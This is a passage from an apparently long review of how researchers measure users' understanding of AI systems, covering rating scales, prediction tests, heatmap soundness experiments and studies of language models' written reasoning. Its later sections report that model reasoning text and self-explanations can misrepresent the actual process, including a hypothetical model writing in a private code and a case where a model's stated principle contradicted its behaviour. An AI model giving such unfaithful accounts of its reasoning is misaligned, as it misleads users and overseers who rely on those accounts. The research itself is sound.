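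Part of the problem may be that people answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A loan officer who agrees with "I know how the software works" may mean only that they know how to use it. Another possible cause, suggested in the 2026 essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people believe they know what they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI system. An explanation that is always on the screen could have the same effect.

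In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion with a decision-support system. Participants imagined they were private lenders on a website. A random forest of 100 decision trees used seven attributes to predict the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which red or blue shading showed how much each attribute had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The researchers calculated these contributions with SHAP, which Cau and Spano also used for their bar charts. Participants could also sort the table, load other requests and get predictions for borrowers they made up.

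Forty people took part with a researcher present on a video call, and 107 took part online alone. They rated their understanding several times on a 7-point scale. A rating of 1 meant they could name the system's inputs and what it predicted. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the attributes, and a 7 meant they also knew the effect of particular values and how attributes interacted.

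| When participants rated their understanding | Average with a researcher present | Average online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing a description of how the system worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

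In six of the eight test questions, participants chose which of five ranges contained the system's prediction for a borrower. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Participants with a researcher present averaged 2.85 correct answers and those online averaged 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing.

In the online group, the explanations raised perceived understanding, but participants' final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations. Answering the questions did not lower the ratings in either group, so participants apparently did not realise how many answers they had got wrong until they saw the results.

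Writing a description lowered the ratings significantly only when a researcher was present. Participants with a researcher present spent an average of 10.9 minutes on the task, compared with 6.7 minutes for those online. Asking users to describe a system before they rate their understanding may therefore make the ratings more realistic only if users put in enough effort.

Six participants thought aloud as they explored the table, and their comments suggest how the overconfidence arose. Each explanation covered only one borrower, so participants had to work out the general pattern themselves. Some remembered striking combinations, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but overlooked another attribute that also affected the prediction. The resulting rule seemed to explain what they had seen but would fail for other borrowers.

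The explanations may have taught people something, but everyone took the test after seeing them, so there was no baseline score for comparison. The test was also stricter than the definition of a 4 on the rating scale. Someone who knew the relative importance of the attributes could truthfully choose a 4 and still put a borrower in the wrong risk range. The final average ratings of about 3.7 were slightly below 4, although disappointment with the test results may have lowered them.

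These averages also don't show whether the people who gave the highest ratings knew the most. Silva and colleagues report relevant correlations, although they did not directly test knowledge of the system. After each suggestion, participants rated whether they understood the reasoning behind it and whether they agreed with it. These two ratings had a correlation of 0.79, while perceived understanding and answering the question correctly had a correlation of only 0.13. Squaring these correlations shows that agreement accounts for 62% of the variation in perceived understanding, and correct answers account for less than 2%.

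The low correlation with correct answers is weak evidence, since participants could work out the answer to a story without knowing anything about the system. The high correlation with agreement is more informative because it suggests that people say they understand a recommendation when they think it is right. For instance, a loan officer who already wanted to reject an applicant would probably find the system's rejection easy to understand. However, the two statements appeared together on the screen, which may have encouraged similar answers. Silva and colleagues also treat results from single statements as tentative.

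Cheng, Wang and colleagues measured perceived and tested understanding in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019). Their 199 participants learned about a university admissions algorithm through different interfaces, which were either interactive or static and either showed the algorithm's inner workings or did not. According to Chromik and colleagues, who based their test questions on this work, interactive explanations improved both kinds of understanding.

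This is evidence that ratings can sometimes identify the better of two explanations, but it doesn't show that they identify the better-informed users. Suppose an interactive explanation adds one point to everyone's rating and two points to everyone's quiz score. Both averages rise, even if the people with the highest ratings have the lowest quiz scores. The ratings would then help a designer choose between two interfaces but mislead a manager deciding which loan officers need more training.

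The designer could also make a mistake if one explanation only seemed more informative, as the sentence about experts did in the study with the robot pictures. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) likewise warned that subjective measures can be misleading in evaluations of explanations.

### Reasons to keep using ratings

Ratings are easy to collect, and researchers can use the same statements for many systems. A quiz needs new questions for each system and a reliable answer key, which may be hard to produce for a neural network. Silva and colleagues collected 3,672 ratings of understanding by adding one statement to each of their questions. They chose not to use a full scale every time because it would have been too much work for participants.

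Ratings can also detect reactions that a quiz misses. In the study of lung scans, quiz scores did not change significantly while the radiologists used the system, but ratings of trust fell among those who saw explanations. Some had noticed that the system gave different cancer predictions for nodules with similar characteristics. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the system may have been inconsistent.

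It is less clear how much perceived understanding affects what people do. Silva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between understanding a particular suggestion and following it, but scores on their full survey had no effect on how often participants accepted the agent's advice.

In the study of throat infections, clinicians' behaviour followed their trust more closely than their perceived understanding. Those who saw accuracy figures or bars for each visual sign trusted the AI system less than the Centor score and recommended a confirmatory test for more of the patients without strep throat (45% and 51%, compared with 30%). Those who saw similar cases reported lower understanding, but their trust was not significantly lower and they did not recommend significantly more tests. This could be a coincidence, as Gomez and colleagues compared only three kinds of supporting information,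 but it is a reason to measure trust and understanding separately.

Perceived understanding may affect whether people keep learning about a system. *Measures for explainable AI* describes curiosity as a response to noticing a gap in one's knowledge, and warns that explanations can suppress it and reinforce a flawed mental model. For example, a loan officer who feels sure of the bank's simplified rule has little reason to ask whether debt matters.

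## Testing whether users can predict the system's output

In a prediction test, users say what the system will do with a case, and the researcher compares their answers with what it does. Such a test could reveal that officer's mistake, as long as it included an applicant whose debt affected the system's output. The researcher doesn't have to interpret users' descriptions of the system or rely on their opinions of their own knowledge. But the score depends heavily on which cases the researcher picks and what users can see while they answer.

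### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In a forward simulation test, users predict the system's output for a set of cases. A user's accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the system's output. The benefit of an explanation is the accuracy of users who have it minus the accuracy of users who do not.

In counterfactual simulation, the user knows f(x) and must find a changed case, x′, that would get a different output. For the rejected applicant with income 3 and debt 4, two of the correct answers are lowering debt to 3 and raising income to 4. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed this test in 2017. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal used a version in which the researcher changes the case and the user predicts f(x′), which is easier to run with many people. Newer work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual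 simulation this second way.

If most changes left the output the same, a user could do well on the second version by always answering "the same as before." Hase and Bansal therefore gave each changed case a 50% chance of keeping its original output.

### Running a sound test

Users first need practice with the system. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without being shown the system's answer.

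Withholding the system's output from users is hard because an explanation of a case often reveals it. LIME, which approximates the system's behaviour near one case with a simple weighted sum, displays a predicted probability, so users can see the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases they explained. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal used separate cases for the explanations and the test questions.

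Researchers can leave an explanation in view during the test to find out whether users can apply it, but they need to remove it first to find out whether users have learned it, as internalisation requires. Loan officers who can see the statement "Income counts twice as much as debt; approve totals of at least 3" could score well without having learned it. A researcher interested in both application and learning needs to test with and without the explanation in view.

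The researcher must score predictions against the system's output, not the truth. Even then, an expert who knows nothing about the system can do well by giving the true answer, because a system that is right 90% of the time will agree with the expert 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that a user who always gave the true answer would score 50%. But the system's mistakes are far more common in such a test than at work, so the score does not measure how often users would predict the system's output correctly at work.

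Hase and Bansal also required users to answer every question. If users can skip questions, an explanation that applies to only a few cases looks better than it is, because people answer only when it applies.

Finally, the test needs a control group. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend randomly assigning some participants to do the same task with the system's outputs but no explanations. People can learn a lot about a system just by watching it, so researchers need this comparison to see what the explanations add.

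### Correcting for chance

The user who believes that the loan system approves every income of at least 3 predicts 88% of its decisions. Part of that agreement would occur even if the user's predictions had nothing to do with the system. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The system approves 14 of the 25 combinations (56%), and the user expects it to approve 15 (60%). If the user's predictions were unrelated to the system's decisions, the two would agree on approval 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.336 of the time and on rejection 0.44 × 0.40 = 0.176 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.512. Observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.75. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

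This user achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance without knowing that the system uses debt. The user who thinks the system compares income directly with debt also has a kappa of 0.75, while the one who knows the correct weights but assumes too low a threshold gets only 0.57. Kappa also varies with the applicants. In the example where every applicant has an income of 3, the user who ignores debt is right 60% of the time by predicting that every application will succeed. Chance agreement is also 60%, so kappa falls to 0.

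### Cases that separate rival models

The user who ignores debt is wrong about all three combinations where the two rules differ, and only those three test whether the user knows about debt. A good test therefore concentrates on cases for which plausible mental models give different predictions. Four are enough for the rules discussed so far:

| Applicant | System | User who ignores debt | User who compares income with debt | User with too low a threshold |
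|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 2, debt 1 | Approve | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| Income 3, debt 4 | Reject | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Income 2, debt 2 | Reject | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| Income 4, debt 5 | Approve | Approve | Reject | Approve |

All three users now score 50%, with a kappa of 0, but each makes a different pair of mistakes, so the researcher can see how each user's model is wrong.

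Davis and colleagues describe a related test in which participants study the outputs of several systems and then identify which system produced a new output. For example, a loan officer might be asked to tell the bank's system from one that ignores debt. The officer can do this only for applicants whom the two systems treat differently.

With this approach, a researcher can distinguish only between mental models that someone has already thought of, although interviews with users can suggest more.

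A user who has memorised the correct answer for all 25 combinations would also pass the four-case test. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses test cases that differ systematically from the training cases for a similar reason. If the two sets were alike, a predictor could fill in the gaps between known answers without understanding the system's reasoning. For the loan system, adding applicants with a debt of 6 would reveal which users had only memorised answers, because their list doesn't cover those applicants.

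### Measuring how wrong a prediction is

Scoring predictions only as right or wrong loses information when a system chooses among many options. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 86 people tried to predict the moves of a program that played a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares. Someone guessing at random on an empty board would be right about 3% of the time. When nearly everyone is wrong, two groups can get similar scores even if one understands the program much better.

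Their solution, called loss in value, uses the system's own ratings of its options:

loss in value = system's rating of the option it chose − system's rating of the option the user predicted

Suppose a bank's system rates three loans 0.71, 0.69 and 0.20 and recommends the first. A user who predicted the second has a loss of 0.02, compared with 0.51 for a user who predicted the third. Scoring predictions only as right or wrong would treat both errors as equal.

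*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to 69 people with no background in AI, who made 17 predictions about a similar game-playing program. Of the participants, 34 saw the original explanations and 35 saw a revised version. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the groups on only one prediction, while loss in value showed noticeable differences on six.

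The revised version listed the program's five best options for the move it had just made. On three of the six predictions, the game had continued much as before, so the list was still a good guide. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had seen the list chose one of its outdated options significantly more often than those who had not. The people who saw the list seem to have used it as a set of likely answers, without working out how the program would rate the new position.

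Hamid and colleagues saw the six differences in graphs, and with 17 predictions, some of the differences could be due to chance. A more basic limitation of loss in value is that a strong player would tend to pick moves the program rates highly, and so have a low loss, without knowing anything about how it rates them.

### When users can see the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of the older prediction studies, tested the simplest kind of transparency, showing users the system's whole calculation. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a statistical model.

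In the first experiment, 998 people saw one of four presentations of a model. It used either two attributes of the apartment or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its outputs. The two-attribute formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After practising on 10 apartments, participants predicted the model's price for each of 12 new ones before seeing it. The researchers measured simulation error, the absolute difference between the participant's prediction and the model's price.

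On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, people who saw the two-attribute formula made much smaller errors than everyone else. People who saw the eight-attribute formula made the largest errors, even compared with those who saw no formula. Both results held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the eight-attribute result, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the result appeared in both experiments. A completely truthful explanation can evidently make people's predictions worse if it contains more than they can use.

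Participants had the formula in front of them during the test, so the two-attribute group's success shows that people can do a short calculation, not that they had learned the formula. A small pilot for the third experiment provides better evidence of learning. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's information about it, and those who had seen the two-attribute formula for earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's. The researchers suggest that these people had internalised the weights. However, participants were estimating what the apartment was worth, not predicting the model's output, so they may have adopted the formula as their own way of valuing apartments.

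The most revealing case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms and priced the apartment at about $1.5 million. People who had not seen the formula predicted a lower price, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout. Ordinary apartments could not reveal this false belief, because their predicted prices would be similar whether or not the model considered layout.

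Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-attribute formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the outputs of the eight-attribute model. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. In the fourth experiment, this disadvantage disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted them from the layout.

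### When users see explanations of single cases

Most systems are too complicated to present as a short formula, so their explanations cover one case at a time. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The explanations were for two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

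In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the system's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for changed cases, first without and then with an explanation of the original case. Before seeing explanations, students averaged 70% accuracy in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test; guessing would give about 50%. The table shows the change in accuracy with explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

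| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most important features | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors: an if-then rule | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype: a similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary: steps that change the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

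Only the two changes with an asterisk were statistically significant. Even if no explanation had any effect, on average one of the 20 comparisons would reach the 5% significance threshold by chance. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out useful effects for the other methods. For example, the 95% confidence interval for LIME's improvement on personal data runs from about 2 to 20 points.

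Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students also had a second attempt at the same questions, and in the forward test they studied the examples twice. A group that repeated everything without explanations would have shown how much the repetition helped. If the repetition helped, the explanations' benefits were even smaller than the table shows.

The five changes average about 6 points in the counterfactual test and almost zero in the forward test. In the counterfactual test, students could consult the explanation while they answered. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was difficult. These averages are rough, but they suggest that the explanations helped students reason about the case on the screen more than learn how the system worked.

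The explanation might not apply to the changed case, even when it was on the screen. Under the Anchors rule for one review, the word "bittersweet" made a positive output likely. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and could not help users predict the new output.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

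*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, found much larger differences between explanations. In the study, 118 people, nearly all without healthcare experience, predicted whether a neural network would find pneumonia in chest X-rays. One group saw counterfactual images, which are versions of the X-ray altered so that the network would give the opposite diagnosis. The other two groups saw heatmaps of the areas that mattered most, made with either LIME or LRP, which traces an output back through the network. Participants used a slider to move between the original X-ray and the explanation.

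The network's diagnoses of the 12 X-rays included equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones of each kind. In a pilot, people had often assumed that the network reasoned as they did, so participants in the main study first gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the network's. Those who saw counterfactual images predicted its diagnoses far more accurately than those who saw LRP explanations (by 1.47 standard deviations) or LIME explanations (by 1.55).

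The counterfactual images, however, largely revealed the answer. They were altered versions of the same X-ray that participants had to make a prediction about, and the changes nearly always reversed the network's diagnosis. If moving the slider made the lungs cloudier, participants could infer that the network had classified the original as healthy, without learning anything they could apply to an X-ray with no explanation. Heatmaps didn't allow this inference, because a heatmap shows which areas of the X-ray influenced the diagnosis but not which diagnosis they supported.

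Mertes and colleagues also asked participants afterwards what the network relied on, which is better evidence of learning. People who had seen counterfactual images were more likely to mention cloudiness in the lungs than the LRP and LIME groups, by 0.85 and 0.66 standard deviations respectively. The researchers treated cloudiness as the correct answer because the network had learned from X-rays labelled for it. This is reasonable, although networks sometimes rely on other features that happen to accompany the labelled one.

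### Newer experiments

Explanations in prose have shown clearer benefits in recent experiments. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations by GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the model's answer. They then predicted, with and without the model's explanation of that answer, how it would answer a changed question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

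Explanations improved people's predictions in the human study, which used 50 original questions with seven variations each. Explanations also improved the predictions of two language models that took the same kind of test with more questions. The weaker model improved by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one by about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted well without explanations. The benefit also depended strongly on how the researchers had changed the questions. A figure for how much an explanation helps therefore means little without a description of the test cases and of who made the predictions.

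Using language models instead of human participants is cheaper and faster, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can predict the output without using the explanations, which makes their scores poor evidence of what an explanation would teach a person. It also reviews recent findings that explanations helped more with skill-based tasks than with knowledge-based ones (Limpijankit and colleagues, 2025) and that step-by-step rationales were much more useful for prediction than feature weights put into words (Hong and Roth).

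In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested their own bird image classifier in a pilot study with 33 people. The classifier calculates the evidence for each part of the bird from that part of the image alone, so its explanations describe its calculation exactly. Participants correctly predicted 51.5% of its decisions, compared with 33.3% to 46.5% for three alternatives. The paper reports a significant difference only from the weakest alternative. The classifiers themselves differed as well as their explanations, so the new one may simply have been easier to predict.

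These experiments add to Hase and Bansal's results but do not overturn them. Prose explanations can help people predict a language model's answer to a closely related question. This task resembles the counterfactual test, where the older explanations also did best. Hong and Roth's participants could see the explanation while making their predictions, so their success does not show that they could predict the model's answers without it.

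### What a correct prediction leaves open

A correct prediction is evidence that the user does not hold a mental model that would have led to a different answer. If a loan officer correctly predicts a rejection for income 3 and debt 4, the officer is probably not ignoring debt. But the prediction is no evidence against the officer believing that the system compares income directly with debt, because that belief would lead to the same prediction.

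Testing users on more cases can narrow down which process they have in mind, but some different processes give the same outputs. In the apartment experiments, the two-attribute and eight-attribute models gave identical prices, when rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all ten ordinary apartments in the test. A participant who thought the eight-attribute model considered only bathrooms and floor area could have predicted all ten rounded prices correctly while being wrong about the other six attributes.

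Explanations can also improve predictions without being sound. Hong and Roth started from evidence that a language model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Users can still learn from such an account how the language model tends to answer questions about a subject, which is enough to predict its answer to a similar question. This improves their functional model of the system, even though their structural model may be false.

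Block and Ragan suggest asking users to explain their predictions and say how confident they are, because a prediction alone may not show whether someone knows why the output occurs. An officer who predicts the rejection and can explain the calculation has shown much more understanding of the system than one who predicts it by remembering a similar applicant who was turned down.

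## Experiments that vary how truthfully the explanation describes the system

A user can learn an explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the system, like the officer who memorised the bank's simplified rule. To find out how much soundness matters, researchers can give people explanations of the same system that differ in truthfulness and compare what they learn. Kulesza and colleagues did this on a small scale with their music recommender, but their explanations also differed in completeness.

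*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports a more precise test with 200 people, in which the researchers set soundness at four exact levels. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

### Moving the highlighted region

Participants saw a jagged line of 200 points and predicted whether an AI system would label it Class A or Class B. The researchers made each line by adding a 30-point bump, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, to a randomly wandering line. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the bump was hard to pick out by eye. A heatmap coloured the part of the line that supposedly mattered most to the label. The bump determined the label and no real AI system was involved, so the researchers knew exactly what a true explanation would highlight.

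One group saw heatmaps that highlighted the bump. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways until it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same.

Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, and saw a heatmap each time. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants had to work out whether a peak meant Class A or Class B. After the test, they described the pattern they thought the system used.

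| Share of the bump that the heatmap covered | Average test accuracy | Described the right pattern | Described a wrong pattern | Described no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The groups with 70% and 55% coverage did significantly worse than the group with fully correct heatmaps (100%). The difference between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 percentage points worse to 1.7 points better for the 85% group.

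The researchers suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, because accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. But the 70% group was only 4.4 points above guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy might have declined steadily on an easier task.

Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed close to chance. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 75%. A heatmap with 70% coverage still highlighted 21 of the bump's 30 points, which might be enough for someone who already knew the rule. The less correct heatmaps may have hindered participants earlier, when they were trying to discover the rule. Only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance during practice.

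Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the less truthful heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. Participants also had no knowledge of their own to rely on, whereas a loan officer might notice that a false explanation conflicts with past decisions.

### Right predictions and wrong descriptions

Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two described none. Someone could score well without knowing the right pattern by using a rule that only partly matches it. For example, a participant who believed that the system checked whether the line rose at the start of the highlighted region would often be right, because a peak begins with a rise.

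The researchers suggest that the mismatch may have arisen because these participants learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate model of the system, or because they knew the pattern but struggled to put it into words. One open-ended question cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The opposite mismatch was rarer in this group, as only 2 of the 14 people who described the right pattern scored below 80%.

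Some participants may have described the explanation accurately but the system incorrectly. For example, a displaced heatmap could highlight part of a general upward trend, and a participant might reasonably report that the system looked for trends. The researchers counted this answer as wrong because trends did not determine the label. Across the four groups, 23 people wrote only about the highlighting and mentioned no feature of the line.

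Participants' ratings reflected the difference in soundness only weakly. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, where only 4% could describe the right pattern. Ratings were also a poor guide to which individuals understood. Their correlations with test accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but mostly near zero in the other groups.

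### Reading too much into a true explanation

Users can also form unjustified beliefs from an entirely true explanation. Suppose the bank tells the rejected applicant with income 3 and debt 4, "If your debt had been 3, the system would have approved your loan." This is correct, but the applicant might conclude that debt is the most important factor, even though the system gives income twice as much weight.

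In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people for this kind of over-reading. Most had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The system predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from seven attributes, such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI). It used either a weighted formula or a single decision tree, both simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate.

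Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. The explanation contained enough information to tell whether one statement was true or false, but not the other, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Example of a statement it could not settle | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
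| Bars showing each attribute's overall importance | Raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk | 68% | About 20% |
| A map of how two attributes change the output for one person | These two attributes matter most for this person | 85% | About 24% |
| A counterfactual that changes two attributes | These two attributes matter most for this person | 53% | 39% |
| The whole formula or decision tree | Raising blood pressure and BMI would lower the predicted risk | 50% | About 27% |

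The three approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression results. With every explanation except the counterfactual, participants did worse than if they had picked one of the three answers at random, which would be right 33% of the time. They rarely chose "cannot infer". The figures imply that they chose it for about 28% of the statements the explanation left open and 19% of those it settled, which suggests they could hardly tell the two apart.

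The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. Participants found the map and the bars easiest to understand, and they over-read both more often than the counterfactual. But they found the full formula or tree hardest to understand and over-read it almost as often as the map. The counterfactual may also have scored better because people who were confused by it could get a point for answering "cannot infer".

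Participants who over-read an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits, though the difference was significant only for the bars and the full formula or tree. Part of this difference may arise because people who are unsure have good reason to choose "cannot infer".

An unsupported belief can still be true. A participant who says that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk may be right about the system because of what they know about health. The study therefore shows that people believe more about the system than the explanations support, but not how often this leaves them with a false model of it. It also used only one statement of each type per explanation, so some of the differences may come from how the statements were worded.

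### Following a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps before they answer. This reasoning text looks like an account of how the model reached its answer, and users may treat it as one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentences in such a text had influenced a later one.

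The researchers used 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school maths problems. To find out what influenced a sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again with no randomness. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Another language model judged how similar the two versions were, and the researchers left out borderline cases.

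Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if the influencing sentence were missing.

Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Participants did no better if they had a technical background, had seen such texts before, or spent longer on a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen-3's.

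One question concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence stated that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting an earlier sentence that repeated this figure from the problem made no difference to the target sentence. The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began by considering what it should find first.

This example also shows a limitation of the method. The model could still read the figure of 60 metres in the problem, so deleting one copy would not show whether the model had used the figure. Even when a deletion changes the next sentence, the final answer may stay the same. The results are therefore good evidence that readers cannot tell what shaped the model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what its answer depended on.

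*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains how reasoning text can help a model without describing its process. It compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory resets every ten seconds. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. The words let the person continue the work after each reset, but the person may do several calculations mentally before writing anything, and may write in a private code.

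They also give a mathematical example. A program can calculate 42 from the earlier numbers in a sequence, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but a list of those numbers does not show the formula. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. An observer would then see 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and could easily misunderstand them. The argument establishes that text can be useful to a model and misleading to a reader, but not how often this happens.

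*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which models learned from maths problems paired with the reasoning for unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of new problems like those in their training, although none of their written reasoning was valid. The researchers caution that useful reasoning may have occurred inside the models, and they did not test whether the text recorded the real computation. Because they deliberately trained these models on mismatched reasoning, the result does not show that ordinary models behave this way.

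Other studies looked at how people use such texts. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants checking a model's reasoning for errors concentrated on different parts of it, found long texts overwhelming, and had trouble following the argument when the model corrected itself. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that even faithful reasoning can make an error hard to find. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning texts made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was correct. None of these studies repeats the deletion test, so its 29% figure still comes from testing two models on simple maths.

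### When a simplified explanation is good enough

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being strictly true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists deliberately include distortions, known as idealisations, in their theories and models. For example, a physics student can learn about motion from a slope with no friction, even though no such slope exists. But Sullivan distinguishes idealisations from deceptive distortions, and finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods can fail to meet the standard for an idealisation.

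Usefulness alone is a weaker standard than faithfulness. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them as well as by how faithful they are, because users may find a faithful account of a system's internals opaque or arbitrary. It also acknowledges that people can be persuaded by explanations that have little connection with what the system did.

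Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence that imperfect explanations can carry real information about a system. They had 18 language models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five language models then predicted the answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

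share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the share would be 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30%. The actual shares ranged from 11% to 37%, or gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that the model's own explanations contained information about that model, beyond general knowledge of the subject.

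However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a user who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would not.

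The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. In the human part of their study, Hong and Roth found that explanations raised 28 participants' prediction accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. A persuasive but irrelevant detail could mislead them. One participant predicted the model's answer correctly at first, then switched to a wrong prediction because the explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs.

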